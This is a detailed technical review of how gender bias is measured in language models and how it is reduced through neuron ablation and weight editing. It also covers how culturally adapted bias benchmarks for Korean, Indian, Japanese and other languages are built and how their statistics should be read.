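Turning off 50 neurons in Llama weakened correct gender associations, such as the one for "sister", more than stereotypes, such as the one about nurses, when measured by the odds between the two gendered answers. The stereotypical answer went from 2.3 times as likely as the other to 2.0 times, and the correct answer went from 12.8 times to 6.5 times. As shares of the two answers' combined probability, these are drops from about 70% to 66% and from about 93% to 87%. The expected answer's own probability fell more on stereotypical prompts (20.6 points) than on factual ones (11.6 points), so that measure alone makes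 the edit look like a debiasing method with a side effect.

The percentages of preferred answers are multiples of 1/80 for stereotypical prompts and 1/182 for factual ones, which implies test sets of those sizes. On the 80 stereotypical prompts, the ablation reduced the number where Llama preferred the stereotypical answer from 63 to 42, and the number where it preferred the opposite gender from 17 to 14. It preferred the neutral word on the other 24, up from none. On the factual prompts, correct answers fell from 182 to 163.

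DiFair gave a similar result, though Veloso and Schütze could use only the 112 sentences in which the hidden word comes last. In Llama, the gap between masculine and feminine words fell from 6.48 to 2.23 points on neutral sentences and from 45.57 to 15.30 on gender-specific ones. The ablation reduced the gap by the same proportion, 66%, on both kinds of sentence. Calculated from these figures with DiFair's formula, Llama's combined score drops from about 61 to 26. Olmo's drops from about 63 to 42.

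StereoSet showed almost none of this damage. With 50 neurons turned off, Llama chose the stereotype on 63 of 104 items instead of 68, and the change in the stereotype's average probability was not statistically significant. In Olmo, that probability fell by a statistically significant 4.1 points. Someone using only StereoSet would report a small improvement or no effect, and could not detect the damage. Veloso and Schütze's warning that bias benchmarks can hide a loss of factual gender is well supported.

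### Is ablation unreliable, or was this list of neurons bad?

Veloso and Schütze conclude that ablation is an unreliable debiasing method. One objection is that much of the probability lost on stereotypical prompts went to a neutral word. "The nurse wished that they" is a good way to avoid guessing the nurse's gender, and for some users that would be the best outcome.

The prompts make it hard to count this as a success, though. Twenty of the 41 pronoun wordings end in "isn't" or "doesn't", after which "they" is ungrammatical, and "person" is an odd answer to a question about somebody's gender. The neutral word also gained on factual prompts, where it's less appropriate. Some probability also went to words outside the three-way comparison. On factual prompts, Llama's raw gap between masculine and feminine words fell by 59%, but the gap between their shares of the three answers fell by only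 20%. This implies, very roughly, that the three words together lost half their probability.

In a separate test on Olmo, Veloso and Schütze switched off the top five neurons for predicting pronouns after stereotyped words, then sorted the model's ten most likely continuations by part of speech. Personal pronouns fell from 308 occurrences to 130, and base forms of verbs took some of their place, rising from 232 to 344. Some of the neurons shared across pronoun tasks aren't specific to gender. Neuron 8701 in layer 28 of Olmo promotes "they", "he" and "she" together, and neuron 2183 in layer 28 of Llama affects whether the model predicts "him" or "he". Removing neurons like these would damage grammar and leave the stereotype in place.

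This points to the selection method. Veloso and Schütze ranked neurons with ordinary integrated gradients, the method behind the Union_IG baseline that badly damaged BERT. They cite Liu and colleagues' work as a reason for this choice, although Liu and colleagues scored the gap between two words instead. Unlike Yu and Ananiadou, they also did not exclude neurons whose ablation harms other abilities. Their more cautious warning against unfiltered ablation as the only method of debiasing fits the evidence better than their general conclusion.

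The list of ablated neurons also fits only half of the test. In Llama, only nine of the top 100 neurons for predicting gender after stereotyped words are also in the top 100 for predicting pronouns.

Mean-ablation is unreliable, since it offered a fairly good tradeoff in Llama but badly damaged Olmo's factual accuracy. In Llama, replacing the 50 activations with averages left the stereotype with the same 66% share of the gendered answers as zeroing did, but the correct answer kept 90% on factual prompts instead of 87%. Llama ranked the stereotype highest on 55 of the 80 prompts, the opposite gender on 23 and the neutral word on only 2, and it still answered 180 of the 182 factual prompts correctly. In Olmo, correct answers to factual prompts fell from 180 to 133, and the average share of the expected answer fell from 90.07% to 57.53%. The paper doesn't specify which sentences the averages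 came from, which may matter a great deal.

The damage came from the chosen neurons. Switching off 10 or 50 random neurons in Llama changed no average by more than 0.02 points, although random neurons are a weak comparison.

Veloso and Schütze also tried to fix this by removing only neurons that appear on the stereotypical list and not on the factual ones. This did not help. Turning off 50 of these neurons slightly raised the probability of the expected answer on stereotypical prompts, from 67.67% to 67.96%, and changed no preferred answers. Llama may have no strong neurons just for stereotypes, or the filter may be too crude, because it rejects a neuron that matters greatly for "nurse" and slightly for "sister". Ranking neurons by the difference between their effects on the two sets of prompts would keep such a neuron.

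With so few test prompts, the percentage of stereotypical answers has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the change from 63 to 62 with ten neurons off in Llama could easily be chance. The drop from 63 to 42 with fifty off is too large to dismiss. Zero-ablation worked best in Olmo with ten neurons off, where stereotypical answers fell from 62 to 52, opposite ones rose from 13 to 22, and the model lost only three factual answers. Even there, the rise in the opposite answer's average share wasn't statistically significant.

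### Edits designed to keep factual gender

Even if the two kinds of gender share neurons, they might lie along different directions in the model's internal vectors. In *Don't Forget About Pronouns* (2022), Limisiewicz and Mareček tried to find the stereotypical part and filter it out using probes (small models trained to read a signal from those vectors). *Dual Debiasing*, by Limisiewicz and colleagues, applies the idea by editing the feed-forward weights.

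It starts from a method called LEACE, which looks for the smallest change that removes a signal. If $X$ is a layer's output and $Z_b$ the stereotypical signal, LEACE finds the matrix $P$ that solves

$$\min_P\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert PX - X\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Cov}(PX, Z_b) = 0$$

Limisiewicz and colleagues prove that this leaves the covariance with factual gender unchanged if the two signals are independent given $X$ and correlate with $X$ in perpendicular directions. They acknowledge that real models are unlikely to meet these conditions, so in practice they examine each direction and keep those whose gender signal is nearly all factual. They find the two signals using 219 professions and 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen".

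The weights below measure how strongly stereotypical and factual gender each shift the model between "he" and "she". DAMA is an earlier edit by the same team.

| Model | Version | Stereotype weight | Factual weight | WinoBias gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | original | 0.234 | 0.311 | 33.6 |
| | DAMA | 0.144 | 0.205 | 27.3 |
| | DAMA with LEACE | 0.118 | 0.171 | 22.9 |
| | Dual Debiasing | 0.128 | 0.187 | 22.9 |
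| Llama 2 13B | original | 0.244 | 0.322 | 35.0 |
| | DAMA | 0.099 | 0.160 | 26.4 |
| | DAMA with LEACE | 0.098 | 0.159 | 26.5 |
| | Dual Debiasing | 0.119 | 0.206 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | original | 0.262 | 0.333 | 36.8 |
| | DAMA | 0.069 | 0.090 | 20.3 |
| | DAMA with LEACE | 0.084 | 0.157 | 18.8 |
| | Dual Debiasing | 0.140 | 0.209 | 18.7 |

Dual Debiasing kept 60% to 64% of the factual weight but also 49% to 55% of the stereotype weight, so it is only slightly selective. In Llama 3 8B, LEACE alone was arguably more selective, leaving 32% of the stereotype weight and 47% of the factual weight. On WinoBias, the two versions are within half a point of each other in every model, so keeping more factual gender information made almost no difference to the score. Accuracy on a school-science test fell by 1.4 to 3.6 points.

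Measurements inside Llama 2 13B help explain why separating the stereotype from factual gender is hard. In each of the 12 edited layers, the edit removed about 99% of the covariance with the stereotype, but also 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender. Yet the stereotype weight only halved, so much of the stereotype must reach the output by routes the edit doesn't change, such as attention or the other layers.

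Limisiewicz and colleagues also found that factual gender is concentrated in a few strong directions, while stereotypical gender is spread thinly over many. If neurons follow the same pattern, a short list of the highest-scoring neurons will tend to include those that matter for "sister", even when the prompts are about nurses. That would explain Llama's results on *GKnow*, though nobody has tested it directly.

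Translation shows why debiasing should preserve factual gender. German and Czech mark gender on many words, so a translation model must often choose a gender. In German, editing the translation model ALMA-R 13B with LEACE alone cut the stereotype gap from 30.5 to 20.5 points, but the difference in accuracy between male and female characters grew from 3.7 to 10.0. Dual Debiasing cut the stereotype gap to 22.6 and the accuracy difference to 3.3. Dual Debiasing was less successful in Czech, where the accuracy difference grew from 2.1 to 14.6, or to 7.2 with a setting that preserves more of the factual signal.

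### Is the neuron too coarse a unit?

Perhaps a neuron combines unrelated functions, and a finer unit, such as a sparse-autoencoder feature, would separate fact from stereotype. A 2023 paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread argued that neurons aren't a natural unit for people to understand.

Work from late 2026 makes this explanation less convincing. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in the model they studied had a single role or one role that far outweighed the rest. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Cammarata informally estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one job and about 7% have two related jobs. inneratom-ai had announced a study to test that estimate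 but had not published the results by the end of November.

A neuron that handles only gender can still entangle factual gender with stereotypes. This is an inference from combining the two lines of work, and neither group reports it as a finding. Neuron 6458 in layer 29 of Olmo looks like an example. Its output vector has "her", "she" and "hers" at one end and "he", "his" and "himself" at the other, and it is among the top neurons for predicting pronouns after names, factual nouns and stereotypes. By that layer, the model represents both "sister" and "nurse" as female, and the neuron does the same thing for each.

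Treating a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as Cammarata does, doesn't solve this problem. Blocking only the activations that push towards "she" would weaken "she" after "sister" as well as after "nurse", and would leave the push towards "he" unchanged. Cammarata also describes how neurons come to detect related things as they develop. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". A neuron for women could come to detect "nurse" in much the same way.

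Using sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, because the model would use a clean feature for "female" for both facts and stereotypes, just as it does a clean neuron. Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis as these features, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. An autoencoder would help if it learned separate features for women and for jobs that people associate with women. Checking whether it did requires the same factual prompts as checking neurons, as well as training the autoencoder.

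It may be more promising to look earlier in the sentence, at the job word, where the model still has different inputs for "nurse" and "sister" and some neurons could respond to one but not the other. *GKnow* would be a good test of this, with neurons chosen for a large effect on the stereotypical prompts and a small effect on the factual prompts.

### What to check after an edit

Each check needs the model before the edit, the model after it, and several versions with matched random neurons switched off.

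1. For factual gender, run the pronoun templates on several hundred prompts with words like "sister" and as many with stereotyped jobs, and compare how far the log-odds between the two gendered words fall on each set. In Llama with 50 neurons off, they fell by about 0.17 on stereotypical prompts and 0.68 on factual ones, the reverse of what an edit should do.
2. For general ability, test knowledge, reading comprehension and arithmetic. The arithmetic matters because removing just two general neurons from Llama-7B almost destroyed it. Don't use the same questions to choose the neurons.
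3. For fluency, measure perplexity on ordinary text and count the parts of speech among the likeliest next words. Then read some longer passages about a named woman and a named man, and see whether the pronouns stay the same throughout.
4. For other kinds of bias, measure the overall lean towards men as well as the stereotypes, and repeat the bias tests for race, religion and age. DAMA removed most of the stereotype weight in Llama 3 8B, but the model's general preference for "he", whatever the word, rose from 0.082 to 0.144.
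5. For lasting effect, repeat the bias tests with new wordings and after a little further training. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making models forget dangerous knowledge appear to hide it instead of removing it, and a stereotype could come back in the same way.

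## Building bias categories and test data outside the West

Most of the tests described so far measure stereotypes that Americans wrote down in English. Translating them into Hindi or Korean is cheap, but a model can score well on the translated items because few people in the target country hold the stereotype, because the translation is poor, or because the target language's grammar removes the difference between the two sentences. Someone who uses such items to rank neurons will probably pick the wrong ones.

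### What translation gets wrong

In *KoBBQ*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023) checked how well the templates of BBQ, the American question-answering test, fit South Korea. They removed 48, including one about Americans' obsession with guns. In the finished dataset, 107 templates needed only careful translation. In another 42, the researchers kept the stereotype but changed the group. Drug use, for example, is a stereotype about poor people in BBQ, but Koreans associate it with the rich. The researchers wrote the other 119 templates, some of which cover subjects that BBQ doesn't, such as the stereotype that people from Chungcheong province are slow.

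For India, Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya (2025) made different changes in *BharatBBQ*. They dropped the stereotype of Jewish people as greedy, which they consider rare there. In a template about terrorism, they replaced nationalities such as Saudi and Syrian with Pakistani. They also wrote 25 templates on caste, the hereditary ranking of social groups, and 41 on regions of India.

Replacing American names with Indian ones takes care, because in India a surname often indicates caste and a first name often indicates religion. *IndiBias* (Sahoo, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) used common Indian names such as Rahul and Anjali. Both are usually Hindu names, so a pair that contrasts them measures a stereotype about Hindu men and women, although it is labelled only "gender". Running the same pair with Muslim and Christian names would show whether the result holds beyond Hindu names.

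The gender associations of jobs also differ between countries. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues, in the *Proceedings of the 6th Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2025), asked five Llama-based models to recommend occupations for people from 25 countries. Some models treated men and women, and different countries, equally overall, but still recommended different jobs for particular combinations of gender and country. A list of "female jobs" from the United States may therefore be wrong for Colombia.

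Adapting an item can also change which stereotype it tests without anyone noticing. One American pair contrasts a construction worker and an actor from "rural Kentucky". Sahoo and colleagues changed the place to "a slum", which turned a stereotype about country people into one about poor people.

Gender stereotypes seem to carry over between cultures better than most other stereotypes. KoBBQ took all 25 of its gender templates from BBQ and changed only the language, and BharatBBQ did the same for 25 of its 28. But starting from an American list can only show which American stereotypes also exist in Korea, so it misses any Korean stereotypes that aren't on the list, and KoBBQ added no new gender templates. Most of BharatBBQ's local material on gender is in 43 templates that combine gender with region, religion or age. They cover stereotypes such as Tamil women being overly traditional and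 women from the north-east being exotic outsiders.

Even when a stereotype carries over, a poor translation changes the score. On the templates that needed only translation, GPT-3.5 correctly answered 80.3% of the questions that gave enough information when a professional revised the Korean, and 65.7% with raw machine translation. Its bias score on ambiguous questions was 0.183 with the revised version and 0.120 with the machine version. All six models that Jin and colleagues tested looked less biased with the machine translation, probably because they understood it less well.

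### Grammatical gender as a measurement problem

Baskara (2025), in *Cross-linguistic Social Bias in LLMs*, uses a scheme by Gygax and colleagues that sorts languages into five types:

| Type | Examples | Where gender appears |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical gender | Spanish, German | All nouns, and words that agree with them |
| Mixed | Dutch, Norwegian | Nouns for things and some nouns for people |
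| Natural gender | English | Mostly pronouns |
| Genderless with traces | Odia, Basque | A few noun, adjective or verb forms |
| Genderless | Turkish, Finnish | Hardly anywhere |

Hindi doesn't fit neatly into any of these. Its nouns and many of its verb forms have gender, but *vah* means both "he" and "she", and *uska* means both "his" and "her". When Sahoo and colleagues translated English pairs that differed only in a pronoun, many pairs became two identical Hindi sentences.

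Pairs of identical sentences lower the bias score. IndiBias uses the same measure as CrowS-Pairs, the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotype, so a tie counts as a pair in which it doesn't. If a fifth of the pairs are identical and the model prefers the stereotype in 60% of the others, its score is 0.8 × 60 = 48%, and a biased model looks neutral. IndiBias fixed these pairs by using *ek purush* ("a man") and *ek mahila* ("a woman"), or names. In other sentences, the verb already marks gender, as in *chahta hai* and *chahti hai*, the masculine and feminine forms of "wants".

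This repair carries its own risk because people tend to mention what they find unusual. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez study this tendency, known as reporting bias, in the same workshop proceedings. If writers assume that doctors are men, they may write "a woman doctor" more often than "a man doctor". A model trained on their text could then assign the first phrase a higher probability because of the stereotype, but the test would score this as evidence against the stereotype. Comparing the results with those from names or verb endings should reveal the problem.

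Spanish and German have the opposite difficulty. A Spanish nurse is either *el enfermero* or *la enfermera*, so the job title reveals the answer before the model reaches the blank. Satheesh, Klug and colleagues machine-translated BBQ's gender questions into German for *GG-BBQ* and found that an expert had to correct the translations by hand. Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter gave models German job titles such as *Autor* and *Autorin* ("author") and asked for occupation codes. Switching between the masculine and feminine forms changed the top five suggestions in 54% to 82% of cases, depending on the model.

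*From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) uses sentences with two blanks, designed so that grammatical agreement doesn't reveal the expected answer. Another way to reduce the problem is to score four sentences instead of two:

$$I = \big[\log p(\text{woman}, a) - \log p(\text{man}, a)\big] - \big[\log p(\text{woman}, b) - \log p(\text{man}, b)\big]$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are two traits, such as "gentle" and "brave". Suppose the log-probabilities are −20 for a gentle woman, −19 for a gentle man, −24 for a brave woman and −21 for a brave man. The masculine sentence is more probable for both traits, perhaps only because masculine forms are more common. But $I = -1 - (-3) = 2$, so the woman's probability relative to the man's is higher with "gentle" than with "brave". *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) scores stereotypes using this kind of interaction between group and attribute.

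When a bias test is translated into Japanese, a single character can introduce an unintended gender cue. In *Analyzing Social Biases in Japanese Large Language Models*, Yanaka, Han and colleagues (2024) built JBBQ partly by translating a template about a couple who want to adopt a child. The translation program turned "they" into *kare-ra*, written with the character for "he", although the couple is lesbian in one version of the template. The researchers kept the word but spelled it phonetically, as Japanese writers on gender often do.

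### Building the dataset step by step

The people who choose the bias categories should include members of the groups concerned. Yanaka and colleagues kept five of BBQ's nine categories and dropped nationality, race, religion and socioeconomic status, because Japanese questions didn't fit the American versions. This made the work manageable, but Japan has prejudice of all four kinds. The scores can't reveal a gap like this because they cover only the questions in the test.

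The choice of categories also depends on who makes it. In IndiBias, Sahoo and colleagues left out sexual orientation, which they judged barely applicable to India and hard to translate into Hindi. BharatBBQ, which shares two authors with IndiBias, has 21 templates on the subject, 20 of them taken or adapted from BBQ. Publishing the rejected categories, with reasons, lets others challenge such decisions.

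**Collecting stereotypes.** Tomar and colleagues put an open-ended form online, received 241 responses from all regions of India and kept ideas that at least three people mentioned. They added stereotypes from earlier research, then kept only those they could also find in trustworthy news or research articles, which left 307. The last filter removes mistakes, but also stereotypes that journalists and academics have ignored. An online form misses people who are rarely online. For the Bengali dataset *WoNBias*, Aupi, Tafannum and colleagues combined online text with surveys and focus groups, which can reach some of these people.

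Asking a language model for stereotypes is faster but riskier. Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same question as their Korean respondents, which was what groups a stereotype applies to, and its answer matched the survey exactly in only 23.8% of cases. The typical failure is a list of traits that aren't specific to any one culture. For example, the gender examples published for IndiBias, which began as ChatGPT or InstructGPT suggestions, include "nurturing" and "submissive" for women and "dominant" and "workaholic" for men.

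The two sentences in a test pair should differ only in the group they mention. One original CrowS-Pairs item contrasted "Women don't know how to do politics" with "Men know how to do politics", which changes the group but also removes the negation. Sahoo and colleagues changed the second sentence to "Men don't know how to do politics". They deleted other pairs that made no sense, such as one in which a rich woman could afford only a dress from a thrift store. A program can flag pairs that are identical or differ in too many words, but only a human reader can catch pairs that make no sense.

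Tokenisation can also distort the comparison of paired sentences. Two different Hindi words can end in the same token, and a program that compares tokens would treat that ending as part of the text the two sentences share. Sahoo and colleagues therefore compared whole words.

**Local people should validate the items.** IndiBias kept a trait if at least two of three annotators recognised the stereotype. If each annotator had a 20% chance of accepting a trait that isn't a stereotype, and their errors were independent, at least two would accept it 10.4% of the time. The rate would be higher if they shared a background and made the same mistakes. All five people who worked on IndiBias were 20 to 35 years old and had experience in language-processing research.

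KoBBQ instead surveyed 100 members of the public on each question, balanced by age and gender. It asked what Korean society believes, not what respondents believed themselves, which makes it easier to answer honestly. For stereotypes with a fixed target group, KoBBQ required more than two-thirds of those who named a group to choose the expected one. It also removed any stereotype that over half of the respondents said didn't exist. These rules are lenient enough to keep an item when 50 people say there is no stereotype and 34 of the other 50 choose the expected group.

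A majority can also miss prejudice against a minority. The number of KoBBQ templates on sexual orientation fell from 25 to 12 after the survey. Jin and colleagues conclude that Koreans have few distinct stereotypes about sexual orientation, but many respondents may never have noticed the stereotypes that gay Koreans hear.

**Report the disagreement.** The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

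where $p_o$ is how often two annotators agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. BharatBBQ's two template reviewers had a kappa of 0.83. If each approved 90% of the templates, they would agree on 82% by chance, and this kappa would mean that they agreed on about 97%. High agreement between two similar people still says little about the country. The votes for each item, split by gender, region and community, are more useful. A stereotype that 85% of women and 40% of men recognise is different from one that 62% of both recognise, although the averages are almost the same.

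### IndiBias in detail

IndiBias has three parts. The main one is a set of 800 sentence pairs, each in English and Hindi. Sahoo and colleagues took 542 of these from the 1,508 pairs in CrowS-Pairs, covering gender, age, disability, physical appearance and socioeconomic status. They used two programs to translate them into Hindi, and five annotators chose and corrected the translations. For the other 258 pairs, on religion and caste, the researchers asked ChatGPT and Gemini for sentences about validated stereotypes and had four people check them.

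The second part is a list of 300 combinations of a group and a trait, such as "Brahmin, knowledgeable". Region appears only in this list, so the sentence pairs don't test it. The third part has about 1,000 plain sentences, such as "Anjali is here", for measuring how gender interacts with religion, caste and age.

The published percentages exactly fit a set of 705 pairs, not 800, so they may describe an earlier version with 163 new pairs instead of 258. That version would have 247 pairs on gender and only 61 on caste.

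The table shows how often eight models preferred the more stereotypical sentence (ideally 50% of the time).

| Model | Gender, English | Gender, Hindi | Caste, English | Caste, Hindi | All pairs, English | All pairs, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuRIL | 52.6 | 54.3 | 44.1 | 50.8 | 55.3 | 55.9 |
| XLM-R | 53.9 | 54.1 | 34.1 | 54.8 | 55.6 | 52.4 |
| Bernice | 56.8 | 51.5 | 42.5 | 57.6 | 54.9 | 54.2 |
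| IndicBERT | 58.7 | 52.4 | 49.9 | 61.0 | 54.5 | 53.8 |
| mBART | 52.0 | 52.8 | 45.8 | 52.4 | 55.6 | 55.0 |
| mT5 | 45.8 | 40.3 | 56.4 | 37.1 | 46.0 | 46.7 |
| mGPT | 55.6 | 53.5 | 51.1 | 56.5 | 59.9 | 54.3 |
| Bloom | 58.8 | 51.5 | 54.0 | 56.0 | 62.2 | 56.8 |

Most of the gender scores are too close to 50 to be clear evidence of bias. With 247 pairs, the standard error is about 3.2 points, so an unbiased model would usually score between 44 and 56. Only four of the 16 gender scores fall outside that range: Bernice, IndicBERT and Bloom in English, and mT5 in Hindi, whose score leans toward the anti-stereotype. The spread the paper gives for each overall score comes from five overlapping samples of the same pairs, so it understates how much the score could change with new sentences.

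On caste, five of the eight models score below 50 in English, while seven score above 50 in Hindi. This may be because models learned caste stereotypes mostly from Indian-language text. But with about 61 pairs, each score has a standard error of 6.4 points, so a larger test is needed.

### Gender combined with caste and religion

For combinations, Sahoo and colleagues use SEAT, the Sentence Embedding Association Test. It measures whether a model's internal vectors for one group lie closer to pleasant words ($A$) than to unpleasant ones ($B$):

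$$s(w) = \underset{a \in A}{\text{mean}} \cos(w,a) - \underset{b \in B}{\text{mean}} \cos(w,b), \qquad d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y)}{\text{sd}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w)}$$

A positive $d$ means the model associates group $X$ with pleasant words more strongly than it does group $Y$. The counts below come from the published effect sizes for the same eight models and include some effects close to zero.

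| First group more pleasant than the second | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-caste men over upper-caste women | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Lower-caste men over lower-caste women | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Upper-caste men over lower-caste men | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Upper-caste women over lower-caste women | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The caste result is similar in both languages, but the gender result reverses. Most models associate pleasant words with women in English and with men in Hindi. Anyone who tested only in English would expect the wrong direction of bias in Hindi.

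Caste can also reverse the gender result within one language. In English, Bernice rates upper-caste women as more pleasant than upper-caste men ($d = -0.40$) but lower-caste women as less pleasant than upper-caste men ($d = 0.28$). A test that compares "women" with "men" would average these two groups of women together.

Some of the caste effect may come from the words themselves, because several terms for lower castes are also common insults. SEAT is also an internal measure, and such measures often predict a model's behaviour poorly.

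For religion, the researchers compared Hindu and Muslim names with words for career and family. They report a stronger bias against women among Muslim names. In English, the gap between men and women is larger for Muslim names in eight of ten models, but in Hindi it is larger in only four of eight, the number expected by chance.

### How the other datasets compare

Three other datasets take different approaches from KoBBQ, JBBQ and BharatBBQ. Yanaka, He and colleagues worked with sociologists on everyday situations for inter-JBBQ, such as renting a home or going to a matchmaking event (*Intersectional Bias in Japanese Large Language Models from a Contextualized Perspective*, 2025). CBBQ, a Chinese dataset by Huang and Xiong, has categories for disease, region, educational qualifications and household registration, which affects a Chinese person's access to local services. It contains more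 than 100,000 examples, according to *PBBQ* (2025), which introduces a similar dataset for Persian. SHADES, by Mitchell and colleagues, collects stereotypes in 16 languages so that researchers can compare them.

| Dataset | Size | Source of the stereotypes | Result on gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| KoBBQ | 268 templates, 76,048 questions | BBQ, Korean research and news, public survey | Slightly less bias than average on ambiguous questions |
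| JBBQ | 245 templates, 50,856 questions | BBQ and Japanese sources, five researchers | Much less bias than for age in the best open model |
| inter-JBBQ | 8 templates, 1,400 question pairs | Sociologists, research and news | Models often chose the woman in questions about marriage |
| CBBQ | Over 100,000 examples | Employment law, news and social media | Less bias after fine-tuning, for all categories together |
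| BharatBBQ | 323 templates, 49,108 examples in each of 8 languages | BBQ, online form, earlier research | High bias in one Indian model in Hindi |
| SHADES | 16 languages | A catalogue of known stereotypes | Differs between languages |

JBBQ's low gender score partly reflects how often the model declined to guess. On ambiguous gender questions, Swallow-70B, a Japanese version of Llama 3, correctly answered "unknown" 78.4% of the time and had a bias score of 6.8 points, so about 66% of its wrong answers followed the stereotype. The equivalent figure for age was 94%. Gender bias was weaker than age bias in both respects, but the model still leaned towards the stereotype when it guessed.

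inter-JBBQ's main result is suggestive at best. In the published examples about marriage, four versions of Swallow chose a woman over a transgender person in nine of 12 answers and never chose the transgender person. In questions about a humanities PhD, two versions switched from the woman to the man when both people became American, and back again when both also received an income. But each answer comes from a single question, and the woman is always person A. A model that simply preferred the letter A would look similar. The researchers acknowledge that they had too few questions for statistical tests, and swapping the letters would be an easy first check.

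There is a problem with the scores behind BharatBBQ's main finding, that models are more biased in Indian languages than in English. Its ordinary bias score is how often a model names the stereotyped group minus how often it names the other group, whether the question asks who fits the stereotype or who doesn't. Tomar and colleagues noticed that this can miss stereotypes, so they added a "stereotypical bias score", which counts the answers that follow the stereotype. KoBBQ's score subtracts the anti-stereotyped answers from the stereotyped ones, which for ambiguous questions is the same as BBQ's original score. The table shows all three scores for imaginary models, assuming equal numbers of the two kinds of question.

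| Behaviour on ambiguous questions | KoBBQ score | BharatBBQ bias score | BharatBBQ stereotypical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "unknown" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows the stereotype | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always names the stereotyped group | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Picks one of the two groups at random | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The new score flags the second model but also gives 0.5 to one that guesses. A model that understands Tamil badly and guesses more often would therefore look more prejudiced in Tamil. IndiBias found slightly more bias in English than in Hindi, with average scores of 55.5 and 53.6, though it uses different models and a different kind of test. KoBBQ's score alongside accuracy is the safest of the three for comparing languages.

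There is little work on other languages. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites a recent survey which found that research still concentrates on a few languages and that few experiments try to reduce bias in several languages. *WoNBias* has 31,484 Bengali texts labelled negative, positive or neutral towards women, so it is better for training a classifier than for comparing pronouns. For Arabic, Lauscher and colleagues published a bias test for word vectors in 2020. For Filipino, Gamboa and colleagues adapted a method for finding which words in a sentence push a model towards bias. The most influential words in Filipino were those for people, objects and relationships, while in English they were more often words for actions, such as crimes. A Filipino test copied from English could therefore concentrate on the wrong words.

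### Genders that a he/she test misses

In South Asia, hijras are a long-established community whose members often identify as neither men nor women, and India's Supreme Court recognised a third gender in 2014. IndiBias includes only "male" and "female" as gender categories. A model could link hijras with begging or crime in every answer and still get a perfect score on a test that never mentions them. Sahoo and colleagues explain that Indian text collections rarely discuss gender identity and that their annotators knew little about these communities. These are good reasons not to invent test items, but also reasons to recruit hijra annotators.

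JBBQ also includes questions about X-gender, a Japanese term for an identity that is neither male nor female. inter-JBBQ includes transgender people, but it contrasts "female" with "transgender person" as if the two were mutually exclusive, although a trans woman is both.

Adding a third word to a template isn't always enough. Many Hindi verb forms have to be masculine or feminine, so a sentence about a hijra may still need one or the other. French has a similar difficulty. Flesch and Burnett found that some non-binary authors writing in French use new non-binary forms, some keep to one grammatical gender, and some mix masculine and feminine. A test that accepts only one of these would penalise a model for following real usage. It is better to ask the community which forms its members use and accept all of them.

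Tests that compare pronouns don't work in languages with one pronoun for everyone, such as Turkish and Finnish. Researchers can instead use names or words like "man" and "woman", with the risks described above, or have the model translate into English, where it usually has to choose a gendered pronoun. Khadka and Bhattarai built a list of occupations and adapted three such tests for translation between Nepali and English. They found that general language models were less biased than ordinary translation systems. Translation tests measure a harm that users encounter, but the bias could come from the model's English as easily as from its Nepali.

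### Shared or local categories

The best argument for using the same test items everywhere is that the scores can be compared. If a Korean test and an Indian test contain different questions, a higher score on the Indian test could mean a more biased model or just harder questions. *From Language to Country to Valence* gathers 12,000 items from Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German, which keeps the local wording. The paper acknowledges that its comparisons therefore can't isolate the effect of language.

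Using one shared list also has drawbacks. *StereoTales* (2026) points out that catalogues such as SHADES test only stereotypes that someone has already listed. It lets models write freely in each language, and defines majorities and protected minorities separately for each one. KoBBQ suggests a compromise. Its labels separate items that transfer directly from new ones, so researchers can compare countries on the first group and report the second separately. On KoBBQ's ambiguous questions, models showed the most bias on the new items, so leaving those items out would have made the models look fairer.

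National datasets can also hide differences within a country. Sahoo and colleagues give the example of traditional dress, which marks a woman as conservative in Rajasthan but as a cultural ambassador in West Bengal. BharatBBQ uses the same stereotypes in all eight languages, so a speaker of Assamese gets the same questions as a speaker of Tamil. Even language may be too broad a unit. In *The Missing Minimal Pair*, which reuses SHADES stereotypes in several languages, language alone explained 6.1% of the variation in scores, and its combination with the type of bias explained another 6.2%. Model, language and type of bias together left about 65% unexplained, much of which could come from differences between individual stereotypes and wordings. Results for each item are therefore more informative than one score for each country.

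Some people also worry that writing stereotypes down helps to spread them. A public file of 50,000 prejudiced questions can easily end up in a model's training data by accident. KoBBQ and JBBQ forbid using their data to train models that produce biased text, but they can't enforce this. Publication can also ruin the test. Sarvam, an Indian model, had almost no measured bias on BBQ's ambiguous questions but showed bias on BharatBBQ, and Tomar and colleagues suspect that it was trained on BBQ.

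On the other hand, most of these stereotypes are already common knowledge, and researchers can't check a model for a prejudice that their tests leave out. A reasonable approach is to publish the method, the categories and a sample of the items, and to share the remaining items only with researchers who agree not to post them publicly.

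## Applying the method in another culture or language

Researchers used English sentences and American stereotypes to find most of the gender-bias neurons described so far. Someone who wants to reduce gender bias for users in India could reuse those neurons or search again with Indian data. Reusing them takes less work, but it works only if the model relies on the same neurons for American and Indian stereotypes.

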